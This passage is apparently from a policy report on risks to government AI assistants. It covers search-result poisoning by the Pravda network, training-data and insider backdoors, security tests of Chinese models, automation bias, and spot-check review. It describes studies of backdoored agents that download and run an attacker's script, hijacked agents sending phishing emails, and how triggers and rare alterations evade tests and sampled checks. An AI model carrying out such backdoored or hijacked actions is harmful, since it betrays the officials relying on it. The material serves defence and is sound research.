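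The network's measured effect on answers is small. Only four of the 416 answers collected by Alyukov and colleagues used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Maristany de las Casas found two links to the network in 300 answers, and NDR found it cited in two of 30 answers. Better-known Russian sources such as RT and Sputnik appeared more widely in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, and closing the Pravda network would not remove them.

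A more direct test is to compare answers with and without the suspect sites. GDI did this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other), possibly because the claims were also available on other sites. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result weakens DFRLab's view that suppliers can deal with planted search results by blocking the domains.

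### GenAI.mil and open-source summaries

All these studies tested public chatbots or models available to any developer, so their rates do not transfer directly to government systems. A government version may run a different model, with its own standing instructions and list of permitted sites, which could make it safer. But its users may also ask about obscure topics far more often than the public does, which would make it more exposed. No published audit of GenAI.mil or StateChat measures which effect is larger.

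GenAI.mil is still the clearest case of a government assistant exposed to planted web material because, according to BGR, its version of Gemini grounds answers in cached Google search results. This probably makes answers more accurate on well-covered topics, but in a data void the assistant may cite a false claim when it would otherwise have admitted it didn't know. A cached copy can also outlast a correction on the original page.

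In NPR's test, Google's AI Overview debunked most of the false claims, while the summaries on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. This suggests that users of a portal with models from several suppliers may face different risks depending on which model they pick.

Turning off search would not remove exposure to planted material because, as ExecutiveGov notes, commercial models train partly on public web text. It would also make the model nearly useless to an analyst who needs a summary of overnight fighting.

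A planted claim can also be harder to notice in a summary than in the answer to a direct question. An analyst who asks about Volnoye by name already has some reason to doubt the report. But if the analyst asks which villages changed hands this week, the assistant may list 12, and the one false entry will look just like the 11 correct ones.

Citations offer limited protection. In a study cited by NPR, about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the sources given. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so a department that monitors only the links in answers would miss some of the material the model retrieved. Asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again may help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that this usually produces a better answer.

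### Several sites, one source

Analysts gain confidence when independent sources agree. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a village has fallen, and that a report of its fall is three times as likely to appear if it has fallen as if it hasn't. The analyst should multiply the odds by three for each independent report:

odds after the reports = odds before × 3ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of independent origins. The odds start at 1 to 4. One report raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and five independent reports raise them to 243 to 4, or 98%. If the five reports are copies of one ministry statement, the probability should stay at 43%, but an assistant that lists five links can easily make it look like 98%.

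The Pravda network mass-produces this kind of false corroboration by republishing material from the same few sources at many web addresses. Other sites also republish material this way. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT, answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German, cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website. The article appeared next to verified sources, and its web address did not identify RT, so an official who had blocked RT would still have received it.

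A claim that started on a Telegram channel can also reach an assistant through Wikipedia, which many models use in training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network's sites across 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Most were in Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580), with 133 in English. The lab sees signs of coordination, but ordinary editors may have added many of the links, since the Ukrainian articles include detailed records of Russian losses. The effect on an assistant is similar in either case.

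An assistant can sometimes undo this by tracing each report to its origin. Claude noted that every report on Volnoye came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, which it could do because the articles named the ministry. If the copies omit the claim's source, both the assistant and the analyst have little to trace.

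## Tampering with the model or its suppliers

An attacker who changes the model can affect every task and every department that uses it, whereas hidden instructions in a letter affect an assistant only while the letter is in its context. A foreign state can try to change the model from outside, by getting text into the training data, or from inside a supplier.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Both methods can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A model with a secret loyalty favours one actor throughout its work, so it needs no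 trigger.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks these attacks by sophistication, from a general political slant through simple backdoors to secret loyalties. It also includes attacks that only make a model less capable, which performance tests catch fairly easily. The table orders the main types by the access and skill an outsider would need.

| Tampering | Access needed | Skill needed | Evidence so far |
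|---|---|---|---|
| Political slant | The ability to publish a lot of text, or control of a country's press | Low | Measured in commercial models |
| Simple backdoor through web data | A few hundred documents that pass the developer's filters | Moderate | Works in experiments on small and medium-sized models |
| Backdoor through purchased training examples | A place at a data contractor | Moderate | Works in experiments |
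| Backdoor through the training procedure | Control of the developer, or a well-placed insider | High | Works in experiments |
| Secret loyalty | Probably the same, with many chances to test the result | Very high | No confirmed case |

A state that controls a developer already has access to the training procedure, so it may find planting a sophisticated backdoor easier than getting poisoned pages past a foreign company's filters.

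### How a trigger takes hold

During training, software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make each next token in the training documents more probable. If a few hundred documents contain a rare string followed by nonsense, each one pushes the weights towards predicting nonsense after that string. Ordinary documents don't contain the string, so they do little to reverse the change, and the model's predictions for ordinary text stay almost the same.

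A trigger can also be less conspicuous than a rare string. Fendley and colleagues describe triggers based on a particular sentence structure, and attacks that affect every text on a topic such as politics. A trigger for a government assistant could be a slightly unusual phrase in a diplomatic note, which a filter for injected commands wouldn't flag.

Ordinary testing misses backdoors because its fixed sets of questions are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 400 million two-word phrases, and the tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker can require two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the backdoor stays dormant during the developer's own tests.

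### The 250-document study

In the best-known experiment on data poisoning, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

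At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would require a very large number of documents for large models.

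Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples. They added examples that taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined how well the attack worked, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

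The study didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage, survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The planted behaviour was also very simple. The model produced gibberish, which could obstruct a ministry's work but would be useless for stealing or distorting information. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples could poison a model of any size. They may be right, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

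### The agentic backdoor study

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour that would be much more useful to a state in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, the same command could serve many purposes.

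The team compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a chat message or a log. The other was any file path containing the company name Anthropic, which would come from the user's own request.

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The ordinary prose worked far better. They suggest that later training teaches the agent how to use tools without correcting the false claim, though they did not test this explanation directly.

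The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent with prose poison, after all stages of training. Each figure is an average over three separately trained models.

| Trigger | Prompts where at least one of 32 tries succeeded | Range across the three models | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% |

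Counting 32 tries is reasonable for an agent that will meet the trigger repeatedly, but the single-try figures better describe one official's risk on a single occasion. With the rare string, the successes were also concentrated in a few prompts. If every try had had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would have produced at least one success on about 44% of prompts.

The gap between the two triggers is probably also due to the different tasks used with them. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up a system, and one published example asks for a remote set-up script, so downloading and running a script is a natural answer. The team had removed download and installation requests from the tasks it used with the rare string. Some of the 92.7% may therefore reflect the tasks rather than the trigger.

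Normal tests did not reveal the backdoor. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean model 58.3%. The poisoned agents never wrote the malicious command on a separate set of ordinary tasks. With the rare string as the trigger, the backdoor worked on only 0.4% of prompts before fine-tuning, even with 32 tries, compared with 13.1% afterwards. The raw model hadn't yet learned the conversation format, so a safety check at that stage would have missed a backdoor that fine-tuning later exposed.

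Success rose with model size, from 13.1% of prompts for the smallest agent to 92.7% for the largest with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test one.

### Why the two studies measure different things

It would be easy to combine these results into the claim that 250 documents can take over a government's agent. Neither study supports this.

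| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | A specific working command |
| Largest model trained from scratch | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Amount of poison in the main result | 250 documents | 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 short documents |
| Time of measurement | End of pretraining | After clean fine-tuning and further training |
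| Success | A large rise in the randomness of the text after the trigger | The command in at least one of 32 answers |

In a smaller test, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. This is roughly comparable to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. The rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, in a single trained model. A similar amount of text had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' test, but here it only occasionally produced a working command in a finished agent. The models and training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed.

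The number of poisoned documents needed to attack a commercial model is also unclear. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 50 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used if the required share stayed at 0.1%, but only 500,000 if the required number stayed constant. Their main models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the results are consistent with either possibility.

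An attacker might be able to get that much material into a corpus. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27% of one widely used training set. Common Crawl already includes pages from the Pravda network, the possible case of LLM grooming. But developers' filters may remove those pages, and a campaign of 50 million pages would be hard to hide.

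### Finding a backdoor

Neither team tested a way to detect its own backdoors. Research on detection is less advanced than research on attacks, and Banerjee and Aarne call every approach they reviewed significantly underdeveloped.

A developer can filter the training data, but the filter has to catch almost every malicious document if a small number is enough to compromise the model. Hu and colleagues note that their prose documents give filters little to detect, because they contain no imitation conversations and, with the file-path trigger, no strange string. Testing the finished model has the problems described above, and even guessing the trigger correctly may not expose the tampering. Someone who tried the rare string on the 4-billion-parameter agent would have seen the command in fewer than one in 50 tries.

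Researchers can also examine a model's weights for suspicious patterns. A department can do this itself if the weights are public, but with a closed commercial model it usually has to rely on the supplier's inspection. Open foreign models therefore have one security advantage over closed domestic ones, although a department would need better inspection tools to benefit much from it.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since the agent must issue the command whatever the trigger. This would suit governments, which rarely see a supplier's training data. It would not help against a backdoor that made an assistant leave a clause out of a treaty summary, because the assistant would take no suspicious action.

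Just Security argues that US testing standards should cover backdoors. Testers can measure how often a known trigger works, but a model that passes may contain a trigger nobody tried, so Just Security is too optimistic in describing the presence of backdoors as measurable.

### Foreign-made models

A government can run an open-weight model on its own servers, because anyone can download the weights. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI, a US testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

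Concern about such models mixes poor security, political bias required by the state, and deliberate sabotage. Poor security helps any attacker, including China's rivals. The political bias appears in ordinary answers, so testers can measure it. Sabotage through a backdoor would mainly benefit someone who knows the trigger, and would be the hardest of the three to detect.

The evidence of poor security is strongest for DeepSeek's 2025 models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

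CAISI belongs to the US government, and NIST's announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But Chinese testers have found problems too. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. A Chinese institute would be unlikely to publicise weaknesses that Beijing had planted, so weak engineering is the likelier explanation.

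Later results also show that Chinese models do not always have poor security. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks against GLM-5.2, using emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It also appeared to withstand tailored attacks better than the other open-weight models in the test, though less well than closed American models. That part of the test covered only one type of attack task.

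Political bias depends on the language of the question. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A department that tested the model only in English would underestimate the bias its China analysts might encounter in Chinese. Like the slant from censored news described earlier, this bias is probably aimed at readers in China rather than at foreign assistants.

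The result that looks most like sabotage comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, each worded 121 ways, and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Lawfare reports that when prompts had no added details, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, although these words were irrelevant to the task. The vulnerability rate rose by up to about half, which would take it from 19% to roughly 28%.

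Deliberate sabotage seems unlikely to be the reason that an irrelevant phrase makes the model's code less secure, although a backdoor would be expected to have this effect. The effect is modest, and these phrases are among the first that anyone would test on a Chinese model. heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms* reports that the model also refused to write code in 45% of cases that mentioned Falun Gong, an obvious clue that a saboteur would want to avoid. The insecure code may instead be a side effect of training the model to avoid these subjects. CrowdStrike measured the model's answers, which can't establish what its developers intended. Whatever the cause, an office that uses the model to write software for Tibetan exiles gets less secure code.

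The benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment cover capabilities, hijacking and refusals of dangerous requests. They do not test for hidden triggers, so they do not rule out a backdoor. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the developers' online services might give different results. A government that uses such a service sends its prompts to the developer, which can change the model without notice.

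### Insiders

A supplier's employee can avoid many of the difficulties an outsider faces. An engineer who works on training could add poisoned examples after the filters have run. An engineer who operates the finished service could alter the model's answers the same day by changing its standing instructions, without touching the weights. That change would be easier to discover and reverse than poisoned training data, provided the company keeps logs that the engineer can't edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programmes to detect insider threats.

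Attackers could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers with fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues note, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less closely than that of web poisoning. North Korea's use of undercover IT workers suggests that at least one state could get its people hired.

Attackers can also use inside access to prepare an attack from outside. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the login details of engineers at an AI company and study how its data filters work. They then publish poisoned code that will pass the filters. Since they change nothing inside the company, an audit that looks only for unauthorised changes would find none.

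### Software dependencies and connectors

The software around the model is an easier target than the weights, as the criminal compromise of LiteLLM and the altered Claude Code settings showed. An attacker who controls an update to a library that passes text between users and models could read every prompt and change answers before they reach officials. Testing the model alone would not reveal this tampering.

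Tool connectors add a less obvious risk because their written descriptions of tools enter the model's context. A hostile supplier could offer a harmless connector, wait for a department to approve it, and later put instructions in a tool description. These would work like instructions injected into a document, except that they would come from a component the department had chosen to trust. To prevent this, the department has to approve each new version, including changes to the descriptions, or keep the connector fixed at the version it checked.

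### RAND's security levels

The American research institute RAND published the most widely used scale for a laboratory's security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale has five levels, based on which attackers a company could withstand. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* that the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which types of attacker could carry out each one.

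Level 1 protects against amateurs, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and insider threats. Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Specific guidance on level 5 is recent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a first revision in May.

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. However, Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, as saying that neither is fully at level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its protections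 were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply-chain controls and giving fewer employees access, and that these measures could slow the companies' work. Companies that compete to release new models quickly therefore have a reason to delay them.

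The Pentagon offers ChatGPT through GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's security rules protect the data it gives to the model, but if an intruder altered the weights at OpenAI before delivery, the Pentagon would receive the altered version.

RAND's levels are still an imperfect guide to tampering, because they measure protection against the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that no equivalent scale exists for integrity. Many of the same defences help, since keeping intruders out stops them from stealing or altering anything. But limits on outgoing data, which are a strong defence against theft because a thief has to move a very large file out of the building or network, do little against a saboteur who only has to bring in a small change. Even a company at level 5 could train its model on poisoned web pages.

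### The case for doubting secret loyalties

No public evidence, including these experiments, establishes that any deployed model has a secret loyalty to a foreign state. The closest case of real poisoning that Banerjee and Aarne describe involves a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. They write that in 2025, text Pliny had placed in public code repositories entered DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass its safety rules. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, so independent confirmation would be useful. Planting a jailbreak is also much simpler than making a model serve someone's interests.

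Banerjee and Aarne take secret loyalties seriously, but they too believe that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. They expect this could change soon. A disloyal model would have to work out what would help its sponsor in thousands of different tasks, and act on this rarely enough to escape notice. Hu and colleagues planted a single fixed command, and they leave open whether behaviour that adapts to circumstances would also survive training.

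A state also has easier options, such as stealing a password. An attacker who poisons the web can't be sure which model will learn the behaviour or whether the target will use that model, and the supplier may replace the model before the backdoor becomes useful.

These objections apply most strongly to an outsider who can only publish web pages. A state that controls a developer can choose the training data, test the result in private and put the same behaviour into the next model. It would also know which tests foreign buyers run, because agencies such as CAISI publish descriptions of them. No investigator has yet publicly shown that a state has used its control of a developer in this way.

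## How a distorted answer reaches a decision

A distorted answer usually has to get past an official before it affects a decision, but human review does not necessarily make manipulation harmless. Official policies rely heavily on this review. The Department of the Interior (2026), for instance, requires human oversight to validate the accuracy of generated output, yet acknowledges in the same policy that subtle biases are hard to detect.

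The argument has four premises: the reviewer can see the source, has time to check the answer against it, can recognise a distortion, and is free to reject the output. Even if each premise held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

Suppose a neighbouring state holds a military exercise near the border, and an embassy sends home 12 reports about it. In one of them, the defence attaché mentions that the army has set up a field hospital, which an exercise of that size wouldn't need. An officer asks an assistant to condense the reports into half a page for the minister, but a foreign state has manipulated the assistant to play down the hospital.

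### Readers who never see the original

The officer can open all 12 reports, but the minister's office receives only the half page, and the minister may hear only two sentences of it in a meeting. Several people may review the text on the way, but everyone after the officer is comparing one summary with another. If three people approve a briefing, only one of them may have been able to notice that the hospital was missing.

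This is hard to avoid because people read summaries so that they don't have to read the original. The attaché who wrote the cable would notice the omission at once, but people who write cables rarely see how headquarters summarizes them.

The Interior Department's policy suggests asking the model which references it used and checking its answers against independent sources. Independent sources could reveal the missing hospital, but a list of accurate references would not.

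### Time to check

State Department posts send about 6,300 cables a day, which would take 525 hours to read at five minutes each. No official has to read them all, but the volume is the reason for using an assistant. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes AI tools that can cut several days of analytical work to an afternoon. A reviewer who went back to all the sources would use up much of the time saved.

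The State Department surveyed StateChat users in August and September 2025. About 3,700 employees started the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse, according to *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026). Among regular users, 90% reported saving time, with an average saving of 1.6 hours per week per task. Those who reported no saving cited reasons including the time spent verifying outputs, the quality of the responses and weak links to their other systems. For some users, checking evidently took enough time to cancel the benefit, though the survey does not show that it took longer than the task itself would have.

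The survey was opt-in, and the department warned against drawing statistical inferences from it. It also can't show whether the 90% saved time because the tool was good or because they checked less. People can also be wrong about whether they saved time. In a 2025 randomised trial described in fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, experienced software developers using AI thought they were working 20% faster but took 19% longer.

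Decision-makers have the least time to check sources during a war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, against Iran to give commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. A commander who waits hours for someone to check the sources loses most of the time saved.

### Distortions that are not false statements

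A reviewer who does have time may look mainly for false statements, because that is what people usually mean by an AI error. The table shows five ways the half page could mislead the minister about the field hospital.

| Distortion | What the half page contains | What a reviewer would need to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "No medical units are taking part" | The attaché's report |
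| Omission | Nothing about the hospital | All 12 reports, including those the summary doesn't cite |
| Ordering | The hospital in the last line, after road closures | A prior view of which facts matter most |
| Tone | "Routine medical support" | The attaché's own wording |
| Selective doubt | "Unconfirmed" beside the attaché's account, but not beside the host ministry's denial | Knowledge of how reliable each source is |

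Only the first entry contradicts a source. An honest analyst in a hurry might make any of the other four choices, so a reviewer who disagrees with one will probably correct it without suspecting an attack. A consistent slant might show up across a hundred summaries, but only if someone compares them.

The altered treaty summary described earlier also works by omission. Selective doubt can be just as effective, because an official who dismisses a true report is as badly informed as one who believes a false one. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Nobody had manipulated the system, but an attacker could try to produce the same misplaced doubt on purpose.

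Training staff only to check accuracy doesn't prepare them for manipulated answers. *Learning about employees' experience and support needs while using AI*, a study by the US General Services Administration, recommends rules of thumb for checking accuracy, and adds that users may be less aware of other risks, such as bias and malicious output.

### Experiments on people who take advice from a machine

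Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for this bias. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

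When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure the AI's influence, not how often it misled people. They suggest that a little familiarity with AI may make people more receptive to its advice, which is a concern for a department whose staff have had one short course.

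In 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, but those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Only trials with wrong advice are relevant to a manipulated assistant. For those, the team's statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

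The cadets did much better, but wrong advice still changed their answer about one time in 12. Checking was unusually easy for them, because in these rounds they could compare the aircraft with a guide and see the right answer for themselves. On the other hand, they had at most ten seconds to make the first identification, and nothing depended on the result. An officer who has an afternoon to decide, and whose reputation depends on the decision, might be more careful.

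Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their scepticism. The number of trials in the calculation is about what one would expect if it covered all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. If so, the 8.3% and 18.2% are probably too low, because they would include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI.

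The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and normally it would be. But a government assistant comes with a security approval and a record of testing, which give an official the same reasons to trust it after someone has manipulated it.

Unlike the aircraft task, most policy questions don't have a single right answer. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes two experiments that are closer to policy work in this respect. Self-identified Democrats and Republicans discussed American political topics with a language model before making a decision. Some unknowingly used a model with a liberal or conservative bias, and others used a neutral one. The biased models influenced people's decisions, and recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. People who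 reported knowing more about AI were slightly less affected. In one experiment the topics were unfamiliar to the participants, much as a new posting is to a diplomat in the first month.

Evidence on professionals is more limited. fp21 cites a Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This is a correlation, and easy tasks might explain both the confidence and the reduced thinking. fp21 also cites a 2024 meta-analysis, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone, and were particularly poor at making decisions.

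None of these studies tested serving officials on altered summaries. The cadets are the closest group, but they were students looking at aircraft, and Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not test omissions. The StateChat survey covered officials, but it collected their opinions and did not measure what they missed.

### Freedom to reject the output

Officials are almost always free to rewrite a draft, but one who rejects a half-page draft at six in the evening has to write another or explain to the minister's office why there isn't one. People who approve an agent's actions face the same pressure to accept what they are given.

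An organisation's habits can also weaken this freedom. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would be at fault for the resulting mistakes, even if every individual had good judgement.

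fp21, a newsletter on American foreign policy, argues that the experts best able to check an assistant's output may also be the most expendable, because their historical knowledge looks easy to replace with AI. It discusses the idea of one officer with an assistant taking over an entire country desk. That officer would have the formal authority to reject any answer, but no colleague down the corridor who remembers the last exercise.

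An official who rejects a distorted answer may not alert anyone else. The General Services Administration reported that only 16% of the people who used its chatbot gave feedback on its responses. An officer who notices that the hospital is missing will probably add it without reporting the omission. The minister then gets a correct briefing, but other officials' assistants may continue to leave the hospital out.

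### Checking one summary in ten

A department that can't check every summary can check a random sample. If it checks one in ten and detects every alteration in those it checks, a single altered summary has a 90% chance of escaping detection. The chance that ten altered summaries all escape is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

Checks sometimes miss alterations. If the department checks a share *c* of its summaries and each check detects an alteration with probability *s*, the probability that *k* altered summaries all go undetected is (1 − *cs*)ᵏ. The table gives this probability when the department checks one summary in ten.

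| Altered summaries | Every check succeeds | Half the checks succeed | One check in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 36% |

Checking more summaries helps most against an attacker who alters many of them. Even if its checks never missed an alteration, the department would have to check about 26% of its summaries to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered ones. If only one were altered, it would have to check 95% for the same chance of catching it.

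When a department checks only a sample of summaries, an attacker does better to wait for an important moment and alter one. Altering ten gives the attacker more opportunities to mislead, but a single discovery may lead the department to search for the rest and close the route the attacker used. That search is necessary because the sample will usually contain only one or two of the ten.

An assistant's good record also helps rare manipulation go unnoticed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If an assistant has been right about the border for eight months, few officers will check its summaries against the original reports in the ninth. Routine accuracy tests wouldn't help much either, because one altered summary in a thousand lowers the average score by at most a tenth of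 a percentage point.

The calculation assumes that the department picks summaries to check at random. The department could do better by checking every summary that goes to a minister. An altered summary would then get through only if the check missed it, which is most likely when the alteration is an omission or a change of emphasis. The attacker could also target a less closely checked summary lower in the department, which an official later uses to write the minister's.

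A state that needs 50 attempts to alter one summary risks discovery, because it leaves hidden text in as many as 50 documents. Failed attempts would produce correct summaries, so reviewing the summaries would not reveal them, but someone might find the hidden text in the files.

### Competing sources and dissent

Defenders of human review can reply that important decisions rarely depend on one summary. The minister in the example will also hear from the intelligence services, the armed forces and allied governments, and will probably follow the news. Rival departments have reasons to look for mistakes in each other's briefings. Governments have always had ambassadors who left out awkward facts, and competing sources exposed some of those omissions.

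The reply is convincing for facts that many people can observe. A field hospital is visible on satellite images, so playing it down in one ministry's briefing may achieve little. The reply is less convincing for something that only one diplomat heard in a private meeting and recorded in one cable.

As with copied reports on the web, agreement between briefings is weak evidence that they are right unless they are independent. If two departments use the same model on the same reports, both briefings may leave out the hospital. Using different models should help, though they can be biased in the same way. fp21 reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested leading models on 400 diplomatic crisis scenarios and found a systematic bias towards escalation.

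Dissent requires somebody who knows enough to object. The State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, but it exists for disagreements about policy, and an official who has read only the half page has no reason to use it. The objection also has to arrive before the decision becomes hard to reverse. A correction that takes three days is soon enough for a speech but may be too late for an order to move troops.

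Experiments on individuals can't measure how well an institution corrects its members' errors. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments to study the effect of an organisation's procedures. A useful version for diplomacy would give one team member the original reports and the others only the summary, then record whether a fact missing from the summary reached the decision-maker. In the border example, the attaché is the member with the original reports, and could correct the briefing with one phone call but would have to see it first.

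## Classified networks and the limits of isolation

Governments keep their most sensitive work on networks with no connection to the internet. An assistant on such a network can't open an attacker's web page or contact an attacker's server, so the image request that carried data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in EchoLeak would not reach the attacker. Isolation therefore mostly protects the assistant against theft over the internet. But many of the other attacks need only a document, and classified networks routinely take in documents from abroad.

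Commercial models already run on classified networks. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that models from major suppliers were being used in classified environments, for example to analyse targets in Iran. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

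### What crosses the gap

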